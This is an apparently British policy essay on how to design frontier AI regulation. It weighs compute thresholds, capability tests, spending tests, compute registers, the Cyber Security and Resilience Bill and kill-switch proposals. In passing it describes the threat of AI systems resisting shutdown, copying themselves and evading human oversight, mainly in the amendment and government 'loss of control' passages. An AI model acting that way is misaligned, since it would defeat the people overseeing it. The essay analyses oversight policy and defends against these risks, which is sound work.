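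This procedure does not use compute to decide whether a model is dangerous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends a similar approach. It warns that training compute does not track every risk or precisely indicate how harmful a model may be, and concludes that a threshold should be used to filter models and trigger further scrutiny. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues for keeping compute in the test because many proposed alternatives are available only after deployment, too late for a law meant to catch dangers beforehand.

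### "Either" or "both"

A drafter would have to decide whether duties apply when a model meets either test or only when it meets both. In an invented example, developers release 200 general-purpose models in Britain in a year, and 12 of them exceed the compute threshold. Perfect testing of all 200 would find dangerous abilities in six, including five of the 12 large ones. Duties would then apply to 13 models if either test were enough, and to five if both were required.

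| Models | Number | Duties if either test is met | Duties only if both are met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and dangerous | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Large, not dangerous | 7 | Yes | No |
| Small and dangerous | 1 | Yes, if someone tests it | No |
| Small, not dangerous | 187 | No | No |

The "either" rule covers 13 models, including seven large ones that turn out to be harmless. The "both" rule covers only the five large and dangerous ones, and misses the small dangerous model. The "either" rule therefore burdens the developers of seven harmless models to catch one more dangerous one, and it catches that one only if somebody tests it. To be sure of finding it, testers would have to examine all 188 small models, an expense the compute threshold was mainly meant to avoid.

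Imperfect tests strengthen the case for the "either" rule. If testers miss dangerous abilities in one dangerous model in five, the "both" rule will cover on average only four of the five large and dangerous models. The "either" rule will still cover all five, because they exceed the compute threshold.

A rule that covers only models meeting both criteria would also be easier for developers to avoid. A company could escape it by keeping its compute just below the threshold, or by testing its model half-heartedly and reporting a low score. If meeting either criterion were enough for a model to be covered, the company would have to do both to escape. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* warns that compute thresholds could encourage developers to game the number instead of addressing risks. Cohere develops AI models and so has an interest in the outcome, but the concern is reasonable, and it applies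 more strongly to a rule that developers can avoid in two ways.

A more basic problem with the "both" rule is that there are no capability test results before training. A law that always required a model to meet both the compute and capability criteria could not impose any duty until the model existed, so it would lose the main advantage of a compute threshold, which is that it can apply before training.

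The best design would therefore use compute alone to trigger notice and testing, and a dangerous test result to trigger the expensive duties. The regulator could also order a test of a small model when it had a specific reason for concern, such as the model being designed for work on viruses. In the example, 12 developers would notify the regulator and run tests, and four or five would take on the expensive duties. The small dangerous model would still go untested unless someone suspected it, and no affordable version of the scheme would close that gap entirely.

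This design also addresses much of the criticism from 2023. Respondents who called compute an inadequate proxy were right that it shouldn't determine which developers face heavy obligations, and under this design it doesn't. Nearly half of respondents saw some use for compute, and most of them wanted to combine it with other measures.

A compound threshold inherits the problems of capability tests. *Beyond the threshold*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that argues for integrating the two kinds of control, notes that a training run of 10^26 FLOP either happened or did not, while capability thresholds rely on contested benchmarks. Developers and regulators would still argue about what a score meant, but they would do so for a dozen models a year instead of 200, which makes it more realistic to test each one carefully.

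### What happens to a fixed number

Suppose Parliament set a fixed compute threshold at the size of the world's largest training run. If the largest runs then grew four- to fivefold each year, after three years they would be 64 to 125 times the threshold. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, the largest run would reach between 6.4 × 10^27 and 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP.

Growth of four to five times a year is an assumption, and shortages of money, chips or electricity could slow it. The result is sensitive to the rate because growth compounds. If the largest runs only doubled each year, they would reach eight times the threshold after three years.

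Companies further behind matter more for the law's scope. If a developer's runs use a fiftieth of the compute of the largest ones and grow at the same rate, it would cross the fixed threshold after about two years and ten months with fourfold annual growth, or two years and five months with fivefold growth. Few people would count it among the "handful" of companies that Labour promised to regulate.

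Whether a fixed compute threshold should cover more companies over time depends on what the threshold is for. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is dangerous today, a similar model will not become harmless because someone else has trained a bigger one. A law aimed at the danger should cover more companies as more of them become able to build such models. It might even need to lower its threshold as algorithms improve.

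A "dynamic" threshold could move in either direction. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to rise to at least 6.4 × 10^27 in three years to keep covering only the leading developers. It would have to fall to 1.25 × 10^25 over the same period to keep covering models with today's abilities, at the rate of algorithmic progress the government cited in 2023. The higher figure is 512 times the lower one, and the gap would be a thousandfold if training compute grew fivefold each year. The government did not choose between these directions in its 2024 response. It aimed to target a "small number of developers", which implies a rising threshold, but it was also concerned about dangerous capabilities, which implies a falling one.

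Capability tests can identify dangerous abilities regardless of how much compute went into a model, but only if someone has to test that model. If the compute threshold rises 64-fold, a developer could build a model with today's most worrying abilities using far less compute than the threshold, and never have to test it. A cautious regulator could wait to raise the threshold until tests showed that models just above it were no longer close to the dangerous level. More models would need testing in the meantime, but the regulator would have evidence for each exemption.

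### A threshold that follows the largest run

Parliament could avoid constantly revising the threshold by defining it as a share of the largest known training run, for example one tenth. If the largest run took 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26. If another developer then used 4 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 4 × 10^26 without a vote or new regulation. The law would keep covering roughly the same group of leading companies as long as they stayed within a factor of ten of one another.

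Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run makes the law less predictable for companies. For example, if the largest known run in January is 10^27 FLOP, a company in Leeds that used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP is in scope. If an American rival reveals in June that it has used 2 × 10^27, the threshold doubles to 2 × 10^26 and the Leeds company drops out, although its model hasn't changed. By then it may have hired a safety team and paid for tests that the law no longer requires.

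The largest known training run can only grow, unless someone corrects an estimate, so a rival's announcement can release a company from its duties but cannot impose them. A developer that knows the current figure might waste money on compliance, but it is unlikely to break the law by accident.

A sudden jump would be more dangerous. If one company trained a model with 2 × 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^27, and every developer at 10^27 would immediately become exempt, even though their models were as capable as before. Parliament could limit the damage by keeping models in scope once they had met the test, or by basing the threshold on the average of several leading developers.

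The formula also depends on information that companies often keep secret. A duty to notify would give the regulator compute figures for the models it covered, but publishing a threshold of exactly one tenth of the largest figure would reveal that figure. To avoid this, the regulator would have to round the threshold or use a less transparent formula, and either would make the threshold harder for developers to check.

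A sensible compromise is for the regulator to publish a fixed threshold at regular intervals, guided by the largest known run. Developers would follow the threshold in force when they started training, so their obligations wouldn't change halfway through a run. If the threshold started at a tenth of the largest run and was updated annually, it would fall to between a fortieth and a fiftieth of the largest run by the end of the year, at the assumed rates of growth. With updates every six months, it would fall only to about a twentieth.

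Cohere also suggested replacing static thresholds with dynamic ones and setting clearer rules for calculating FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends a mechanism for updating the threshold. Parliament would have to give someone the power to make those updates and decide how far they could change whom the law covers.

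## The case for naming developers and leaving the detail to regulations

Labour's manifesto promised to regulate a "handful of companies". Compute thresholds and capability tests apply to models, so they cover those companies only indirectly. Parliament could instead impose duties on a developer because of its size or spending, or because a regulator had named it. Those duties would cover everything the developer did with AI.

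### Why regulate the whole company

This approach is called entity-based regulation. Its best-known defence is *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball, who also wrote the Hyperdimensional essay against compute thresholds, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan. They argue that some serious risks have little to do with the features of any particular model. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign state steals it. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent this. A law that regulates only how developers handle their models would miss these failures.

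Models can also be more dangerous when used together. In one of the paper's examples, a developer has a highly capable AI agent without dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has it. Testers who assess each model separately might reasonably pass both without considering what the agent could do using the other model. Similarly, hundreds of small models working in parallel might match one large model, even if each is far below a compute threshold.

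A developer could also use a model it never releases to trade on the financial markets, look for intruders in its own network or help train the next model. A hidden fault in the unreleased model could spread to later products. A law whose duties began at release would not have applied to OpenAI's Astra when the company paused some work on it in August 2026.

A company-wide law also avoids having to define a "new model". Developers constantly fine-tune their models, combine them and connect them to new tools, and requiring a full safety report after every small change makes little sense. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers instead report at regular intervals on whatever they are training, storing or running, and also when they make a decision likely to bring a large gain in capability.

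Supporters of naming developers compare them to banks. American regulators can approve drugs one by one because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a bank's own failures can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. AI developers resemble banks in this respect because they keep running and changing their products after the sale.

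This argument is convincing about what the duties should cover but less decisive about who should have them, because a law can identify a company by a model it has trained and then regulate the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves discuss a statute that could apply company-wide duties to any developer that had trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP. They think a test based on the company would be better in the long run, but call this a sensible intermediate step.

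### A test based on spending

The paper includes sample wording for the test it recommends, which would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or planned to spend that much in the current one. The figure is illustrative. Legislators could choose another, count only spending on compute, or combine the two.

The company in Leeds would find this test easy to apply. It knows its budget in January, and a regulator could check its accounts later. The sample wording does refer to capability, since it covers research aimed at models with abilities comparable to typical human thinking or better, but only to separate general-purpose AI from other kinds of research. Almost any company spending a billion dollars on AI would know which kind it was doing.

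A company might try to avoid regulation by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has ways to deal with such arrangements, such as the tests of common control in banking. They also expect so few companies to be near the frontier that any attempt to do this would be obvious.

The harder objection is that a spending test would miss a newcomer that builds a powerful model cheaply. The test would still cover a start-up that has just raised several billion dollars, because it refers to planned spending.

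For example, the Leeds company's planned run would use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A chip that can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% of that speed, would need about 83 million hours to do the work. If renting a chip cost $2 an hour, the run would cost about $167 million. The company would be above a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but would have to spend about another $833 million on staff, experiments and other runs before the spending test covered it.

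Ball and Ramakrishnan concede a broader version of this point, that rules for the biggest spenders may not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They say they have no very good answer for the remaining developers, but argue that the leading firms would still need rules of their own. A compute threshold leaves much the same gap, because it excludes developers whose models are trained with less compute.

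They expect a spending test to need updating less often than a compute threshold. They are probably right, because a given sum buys more training compute each year as chips get cheaper. But spending grows too. A developer that spends $125 million this year and doubles its budget annually will reach $1 billion in three years.

### Two British precedents

British law already uses numerical tests to decide which technology companies have extra duties. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 sets its threshold in the statute itself, while the Online Safety Act 2023 leaves its thresholds to regulations.

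The 2024 Act allows the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to impose special rules on very large technology companies that it has designated as having "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity, such as internet search. The CMA can designate a company only if its corporate group has an annual turnover of more than £25 billion worldwide or more than £1 billion in the UK. Counting the whole group's turnover prevents a company from staying below the threshold by splitting its business among subsidiaries.

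To designate a company that meets the turnover test, the CMA must also find that the company has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. The CMA normally has up to nine months to investigate, and a designation lasts five years.

A frontier AI law could use compute in the same way. Parliament would set a minimum in the Act, and a regulator would choose which developers above it to designate. Developers below the minimum would know that they could not be designated, and training a large but harmless model would not automatically bring heavy duties. The disadvantage is that designation is slow. The CMA's powers began in January 2025, and it made its first designation, of Google in general search, in October. The Leeds company would start and finish its model in the same ten months. A regulator would therefore have to begin investigating when a developer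 gave notice of a training run, or designate the developer before the run began.

Turnover would be a poor test for frontier AI, because a laboratory can train a dangerous model before it has sold much, and many companies with large sales train no models. That is a good reason to measure spending on AI instead.

A sum of money in an Act also goes out of date more slowly than a compute figure. With inflation at 3% a year, £25 billion would be worth about £22.9 billion in today's money after three years. If the compute used in the largest training run grew fourfold a year, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run would be a sixty-fourth of the size of the largest run after the same period. The CMA's example therefore supports putting a sum of money in an Act much more than it supports putting in 10^26 FLOP.

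The Online Safety Act contains no user numbers. It requires ministers to set them in regulations, after the regulator, Ofcom, has done research and given advice. The regulations, which came into force in February 2025, put a social media service in Category 1, which has the most duties, in either of two cases:

- It has more than 34 million monthly users in the UK and uses a content recommender system, meaning software that chooses what to show people.
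- It has more than 7 million monthly users in the UK, uses a recommender system and lets users forward or share other people's posts.

Search engines with more than 7 million UK users form another category, and services with direct messaging and more than 3 million users form a further one. British law already uses these compound thresholds, in which a service must meet every part of a condition. A site with 50,000 users therefore stays out of Category 1 even if it is very harmful. In an AI law, compute would take the place of the user count, and capability would take the place of the service's features.

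While the Online Safety Bill was in the Lords, Baroness Morgan, a Conservative peer, led a successful campaign to let ministers put small but risky services in Category 1, the top category. Ministers followed Ofcom's advice and didn't use this power, so every route into Category 1 still depends on having millions of users. The same could easily happen with a frontier AI law. Parliament could insist that ministers be able to cover small, dangerous models, and ministers could then write regulations that cover only large ones.

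### Act, regulations or guidance

Regulations can be slow. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, and its thresholds took effect 16 months later. At fourfold annual growth, the largest training runs would have grown more than sixfold in that time. A frontier AI Act that left its first compute threshold to regulations might cover nobody for more than a year. Parliament could avoid this gap by putting a starting figure in the Act and letting ministers change it by regulations.

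Companies can also challenge regulations in court. The Wikimedia Foundation asked the High Court to overturn the Category 1 rules because they might cover Wikipedia, which it runs. It lost in August 2025. A number in an Act of Parliament would be safer from challenge because British courts can't strike it down, although companies could still argue about what it meant.

A regulator can change its guidance faster than ministers can change regulations. But guidance shouldn't normally set the figure that decides who has legal duties, because the regulator would then be choosing whom to regulate without a vote in either House. Guidance is better suited to the counting rules, since engineers will keep finding new cases and Parliament can't debate each one. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether a developer should count the compute it used to generate artificial training data, or count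 repeated work twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint. The answers could move a developer above or below the threshold, so the Act should at least say what the total is meant to measure.

### How AI agents got into the cyber security bill

Parliament faced a similar choice in 2026 with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill, introduced in November 2025, expands the UK's 2018 rules on network and information systems, which require organisations such as hospitals and energy companies to protect their computers and report serious incidents. According to Westminster Brief, a minister described the main additions in the Lords on 14 July 2026: data centres above certain thresholds, companies that manage large flows of electricity to smart appliances, and medium and large companies that run other organisations' IT. Regulators could also designate the most important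 suppliers to the services the bill covers as "critical suppliers".

AI developers were not on this list. Narayan defended a tight focus on essential services at the Commons second reading in January, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate* (2026).

UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that several peers wanted to go further. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the digital services that the bill regulates, alongside search engines, partly to make ministers say whether the bill already covered language models and AI agents. Small businesses are normally exempt from this part of the rules. Kidron also proposed removing the exemption for any provider that posed a risk out of proportion to its size, which would have been one way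 to deal with low-cost newcomers.

Another amendment would have set "red lines" for the AI products in scope. A provider would have had to show that its product could not, for example, resist shutdown, copy itself in ways that threatened a system's data, or help hostile groups develop biological weapons for attacks on critical infrastructure. AISI would have had to approve each product before anyone could offer it in the UK.

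The weakness of this plan was its scope. It would have regulated a large part of the software industry instead of a handful of companies, because "an AI product or service" could include a medium-sized retailer's shopping assistant as well as the most powerful model in the world. With no compute threshold or other filter, AISI's hundred or so technical staff might have had to assess thousands of harmless products.

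Clement-Jones also tabled a much narrower clause, which would have given AISI powers over "frontier AI systems" that threatened essential services. Ministers would have defined the term in regulations by reference to training compute, capabilities or anything else they considered appropriate. This clause was the closest the bill came to a compute criterion, but it left both the choice of test and the threshold to ministers.

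A fourth proposal attracted the most press coverage, including *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026). It would have allowed ministers to take powers to shut down data centres, or AI systems in wide use, during an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. The test for AI systems was how widely people used them, regardless of how developers had trained them. Ministers would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of using the powers.

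These attempts to bring AI into the bill failed in Grand Committee. Peers don't vote there, so a single objection is enough to keep an amendment out. But ministers were already exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026), published on 4 September.

On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said that the government would "explore strengthening" the bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including loss of control, where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight. The government would also look at how organisations could report near misses, an idea Baroness Harding had already proposed for cyber incidents in general. On the same day Narayan (2026), in *Artificial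 Intelligence Policy*, told the Commons that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own technology.

A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled a new clause on loss of control of AI agents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the clause's purpose as finding out how AI cyber security incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. Regulations and consultation with industry would follow. The Lords agreed to the clause on 26 October, two weeks after the government said it was exploring the subject.

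The clause leaves the meaning of "AI agent" to regulations. The government had described loss of control in terms of what an AI system does, and even a small model can evade human oversight if it is connected to the right tools. Training compute is therefore not an obvious criterion for the scheme, although ministers could refer to it in the definition.

Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords amendments on 24 November. The Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, so the bill was close to becoming law in early December.

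### Whether the clause reaches foreign developers

The sharpest criticism of the clause came from Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, published on the website UnHerd two days before the Lords agreed to the clause. She argued that the government would be able to regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with very broad discretion to inspect them, test their platforms and make developers test their models, and that it could impose sanctions on those that refused.

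Smith would reach foreign developers through their British customers. If an energy company or a data centre uses a developer's model, or builds on one whose weights anyone can download, the developer might count as a critical supplier. The government describes the clause much more narrowly. It concentrates on protecting essential services and learning from incidents, and doesn't present the clause as a way to supervise AI laboratories.

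Smith is right that being based abroad would not in itself exempt a developer. *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a briefing by the London law firm Travers Smith, explains that the bill covers organisations that provide the relevant services in the UK, wherever they are established. An American developer that sells a model directly to a British power company could plausibly become a critical supplier.

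But a sale to a power company would bring the developer into scope only if a regulator designated it, and the government says designation is meant for the most important suppliers. It is uncertain how strictly regulators would apply that limit. Lord Ravensdale was worried enough to propose that they should not designate a supplier merely because it served one essential operator. Smith's open-weight example is weaker, because an energy company can download a model from a third party without any contract with the developer, who may not even know about it. It would be hard to call that developer a supplier.

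The clause could therefore reach some foreign developers, and how many depends on decisions regulators and ministers have yet to make. The narrower account describes how the present government expects to use the power, but it would not bind a later minister who wanted to use the full legal scope.

The government had also tabled a more indirect way to deal with foreign technology in the same bill. Ministers could order a British operator of an essential service to stop using, remove or modify a product they considered a risk to national security. The order would bind the British user, wherever the seller was based. This is easier to enforce than a fine on a company with no British assets, but it would not make the developer test its model. If the developer refused to cooperate, the practical penalty would be the loss of British customers, and Britain would lose access to the model.

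### What Parliament gives up

Ministers have a reasonable case for leaving definitions to regulations. The cyber security bill has been in Parliament for more than a year, and a definition of "AI agent" written in November 2025 might already look dated. With regulations, officials can consult engineers first and correct mistakes without waiting for another bill.

The drawback is that Parliament agrees to a power before it knows whom the power will cover. Smith was too pessimistic in complaining that 26 October was likely to be the only real chance for either House to examine the clause, since the Commons considered the Lords amendments a month later. But the clause arrived after the stages at which both Houses normally go through a bill line by line, and neither House had a definition of "AI agent" to examine.

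Members will have less influence over the regulations, which they cannot amend and very rarely reject. A peer who liked most of a definition but wanted to exclude university research could not propose that change. As a partial remedy, Clement-Jones had suggested that ministers hold an open consultation of at least eight weeks, and publish a response, before using some of the bill's main powers. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that the Lords committee that examines delegated powers had objected to a much smaller power in the same bill. That power only let ministers change which subjects their own reports on the legislation had to cover.

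Leaving a term undefined in an Act gives ministers more freedom than leaving out a number. If an Act imposed duties above a compute threshold and left only the figure to regulations, Parliament would know that the law was about large training runs. But if the Act left "AI agent" undefined, the term could mean an experimental system that runs for days without supervision or a program that books meetings.

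A frontier AI Act could limit this freedom and still allow the threshold to move. Parliament could start it at 10^26 FLOP and let ministers raise or lower it within a fixed range, under the affirmative procedure and after published advice from AISI. Any figure outside the range would need a new Act. If ministers could raise the threshold up to a hundredfold, and did so only to keep pace with the largest training runs, they would reach the top of the range in about three years and four months at fourfold annual growth in compute, or two years and ten months at fivefold. Parliament would then have to decide again which developers the law should cover.

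## The case for monitoring compute as a resource

Compute thresholds, capability tests and spending tests all depend heavily on what developers tell the regulator about themselves. The government could also get information from the companies that supply the computing power, much as the tax authority learns about wages from employers as well as from workers.

Monitoring compute as a resource would mean overseeing capacity instead of individual training runs. For example, a cluster of 35,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40% of that speed, performs about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. That is enough to train the model the company in Leeds is planning. In the same time, the chips could instead train a dozen models at 10^25 FLOP each, or answer chatbot users' questions. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP for a single run would apply only to the Leeds model, and only if the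 company admitted to training it. A regulator that monitored capacity would know about the cluster in all three cases, but would not know how the company was using it.

The 2023 call for cloud companies to check their largest AI customers rested on similar reasoning. The draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, contains a much more detailed version.

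### Where compute appears in the draft

Under clause 4, the Home Secretary must make regulations that specify compute as an "ASI precursor resource". This means a measurable input that is essential to a process that materially contributes to developing artificial superintelligence (ASI). The Home Secretary could add other resources later. These regulations would follow the negative procedure, which means they stand unless either House of Parliament votes against them.

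The clause defines compute as the capacity to perform calculations on chips or systems "designed or configured primarily" to speed up AI work. Ordinary office servers would not count, but a warehouse of gaming cards set up for AI probably would. The definition covers idle chips as well as those in use, and it doesn't mention training.

Clause 12 contains the monitoring duties. The Home Secretary could designate anyone who produces, supplies, distributes, controls or makes available compute in the UK, so the duties could cover chip distributors as well as cloud companies. Providers with a large share of national supply would have priority. The Home Secretary would need only to give notice with reasons to designate a provider, but would need the approval of both Houses to remove one, so mistakes would be awkward to correct.

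A designated provider would have two main duties:

- It would keep a register of its customers, with the amount of compute each one received and the purpose, as far as the provider knew it. The Home Secretary could ask to see the register at any time.
- It would send the Home Secretary regular returns with its total capacity, the share taken by each customer above a set proportion, and any material change since the last return.

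Every provider, designated or not, would also have to report any suspicion that someone was using its compute to commit an offence under the Act.

The enforcement clauses also cover compute. Inspectors could enter a designated provider's premises. If continued use of particular computing resources created a material risk of contributing to superintelligence, the Home Secretary could order a person who was breaking the law, or likely to break it, to stop using them. After a conviction for developing superintelligence, the court would have to confiscate the relevant hardware along with the model, and would normally have to order its destruction.

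### A very broad offence with no compute figure

The draft contains no FLOP figure, and using a large amount of compute would not be an offence. The prohibitions depend on what AI systems can do and on one kind of research.

Clause 3 defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Unlike the government's definition of frontier AI, this definition doesn't depend on how good competitors' models are. Intentionally or recklessly developing such a system would be a crime with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

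The difficulty is that a wide range of work counts as helping to develop such a system. It includes work designed to materially improve any of four "precursor skills" that an AI system can exercise without meaningful human control: breaking into computers, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. A security company that trained an AI agent to find ways into its clients' networks could easily fall under the first, even if the clients had asked for this. Beneficial intent would not be a defence.

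A separate offence, with the same penalties, would cover automated AI research and development. It would apply to work aimed at letting AI systems do a substantial part of AI research when nobody had approved their methods before each material stage. Because there is no minimum size, a university group that built an agent to design and test small models overnight might commit the offence on a single desktop computer.

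A compute threshold would exempt the university group and probably the security company. ControlAI has a reason for its approach, since a developer can improve a dangerous skill with little extra compute. The draft also has some protections. The precautions that ministers prescribe for developers would have to be proportionate to the risk, and people who reported accidental breaches could avoid prosecution if they had taken the required precautions. An individual would have a defence if they did not intend to take part in the prohibited activity, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it.

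These protections mostly help people who break the law by accident, so they would do little for the security company, which was improving its agent on purpose. As drafted, the offence is too broad for a law aimed at a few companies.

### Who supports the draft

ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with helping to write it. The group published the bill on 7 September 2026, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Alex Sobel presented it to the Commons the next day. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists his speech as a ten-minute rule motion, which gives a backbencher a short slot to argue for a new bill.

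Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reported that Sobel told MPs a superintelligent AI would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". Bills introduced in this way very rarely become law, and the government said this one was not the "right approach".

ControlAI's general campaign has much wider support. Sobel says over 125 parliamentarians back it. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds among its supporters. They call on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems. But the statement doesn't mention compute registers or life sentences, and some of its supporters may well dislike both.

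### What the government would learn about a customer in Leeds

Suppose the draft became law and the company in Leeds rented its 35,000 chips from a designated British provider, starting on 5 January. The provider would record in its register the company's name, the number of chips and a purpose such as "training a language model". It would have no duty to find out more, and it might know very little, because cloud companies don't usually look at what their customers are running.

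If the provider had 100,000 chips, the company would be using 35% of them. The draft leaves the reporting proportion to regulations. If ministers set it at 10%, the company would appear in the provider's next return. With quarterly returns, that would be at the end of March, 12 weeks into the 14-week run. Officials could ask for the register earlier, but they would need a reason to look. Requiring developers to notify the regulator before training, as under a compute threshold, would give much earlier warning.

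A percentage is also the wrong measure. If the provider had 500,000 chips, the same customer would use only 7% of them and would not appear in the return. Yet a designated provider with 100 chips would have to name a customer who rented 11. A company could also stay below 10% at any single provider by renting from several. It would be better to report every customer who rents more than a fixed number of chips, and to add up what each customer rents from different providers.

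Once officials knew about the cluster, they could calculate the most training it could have done. At full speed, 35,000 chips would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. If the company reported a training run of 10^27 FLOP, or claimed to have no access to large amounts of compute, officials would know something was wrong. But if it reported a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP and said the chips had spent the rest of the time serving customers, officials could not use the register to disprove this. The register would contain nothing about the model's size, training data or abilities.

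The draft also has a gap for developers that own their chips. If the company in Leeds built its own data centre, it would "control" compute in the UK, so the Home Secretary could designate it and make it report its total capacity. But the register is a list of customers, and the company would have none. The government would know that the chips existed but would have to send an inspector to learn how the company was using them. This is a serious weakness because many of the largest developers could afford to build their own data centres.

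Providers could object that the register would reveal commercial secrets. A rival would gain a lot from knowing that a company had just rented 35,000 chips for 14 weeks. Under the draft, which partly addresses this concern, the government would publish the list of designated providers but not their customers, and could use the information only to carry out its functions under the Act or to investigate offences. However, the draft creates no specific offence for an official who leaks the information. Providers would be right to ask for one, and it would be easy to add.

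### If the training happens abroad

Suppose the Leeds company rented its chips in Norway instead. The Home Secretary could designate only those who supplied or controlled compute "in the United Kingdom". A Norwegian provider with a customer in Leeds might meet that test, but if it had no staff or property in Britain, the government would struggle to make it send returns.

The criminal offences would be easier to apply. Activities count as taking place in the UK if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps happens there. Engineers in Leeds who designed the model and directed its training could therefore break the law even if every chip was in Norway. The government could prosecute them but would have lost its main way of finding out about the run.

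An American company that trained a model in Texas with American staff would commit no offence and would not appear in any British register. Most frontier AI is trained abroad in this way. A register of British compute would cover only a small part of the world's frontier training, and probably the least worrying part.

ControlAI presents a British ban as a first step towards an international agreement. Under the draft, the Home Secretary would have to seek a worldwide prohibition and hold ministerial meetings on it at least twice a year. An annual report to Parliament would also have to assess how much compute was available worldwide and who was using it. Sobel wants AI safety to be part of Britain's G20 presidency. Other countries might not follow. Out-Law reported that the American senator Bernie Sanders was expected to propose a similar ban, but thought it unlikely to get far in a Republican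 Congress.

A more practical argument is that registers are easiest to set up before large clusters are built. Most of Labour's planned expansion of sovereign compute is still to come, so providers could build record-keeping into new data centres more cheaply than adding it later. This supports starting with a small reporting scheme, but it doesn't require the draft's criminal offences.

### Why the cyber security bill counts megawatts

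The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill contains the closest thing to a capacity test in a British government bill. As introduced, it covers data centres with a rated IT load of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts for "enterprise" data centres, which a company runs only for its own IT needs. Rated IT load is roughly the maximum electrical power that a site can supply to its computing equipment.

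The purpose is to protect services that people depend on. If a data centre fails, hospitals may lose access to their records and shops may be unable to take payments. A site that draws more power usually runs more equipment for more customers, so its failure is likely to cause more disruption. The higher threshold for enterprise sites makes sense because fewer outsiders rely on them. For AI risk, enterprise sites would need the lower threshold, because a developer training a secret model in its own building is more worrying than one that rents from a regulated provider.

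A site's size in megawatts does not indicate what kind of chips it has or what they are doing. A 1-megawatt site might be full of email servers. If it held only AI chips, and each needed 1.25 kilowatts including its share of the servers and network, it could power 800. At the speed assumed earlier, they would take almost ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP. A 10-megawatt site filled with the same chips would take about a year. The Leeds company's cluster would draw about 44 megawatts, so the bill would cover the site whoever owned it. But the bill would also cover many sites that could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

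The duties are different too, because operators don't have to report who is training what. The bill could still help with monitoring, because a cluster large enough for frontier training needs tens of megawatts and is hard to hide. A regulator looking for such clusters could start by asking which of the largest sites covered by the bill contain AI chips.

### Proposals to shut down data centres

During 2026, members of both Houses tried to use the same bill to create emergency powers, which the press called a "kill switch". Sobel proposed the Commons version, working with ControlAI. Its text, given in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would have let ministers take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems running in them, in an AI security or operational emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* notes that the amendment might also have given superintelligence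 its first legal definition.

According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, data centre operators would have had to install shutdown equipment and practise using it. The government would have given them as much notice as it could, and they could have challenged its decision in the High Court. After an incident, they would have had to reduce the risk and start monitoring for further incidents before reopening. Eleven MPs supported the proposal, including former Conservative science minister George Freeman and Labour's John McDonnell.

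The Commons clause did not become part of the bill, and Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the Lords. He called them a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it could damage critical infrastructure (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

Both versions would have applied directly to data centres in Britain, and neither used a compute threshold. But before a minister can switch off a dangerous system, they have to know which building it is in, and a customer register could help to identify it. Without a register, the government might have to shut down a whole data centre to stop one customer, which would cut off some of the services the bill is meant to protect.

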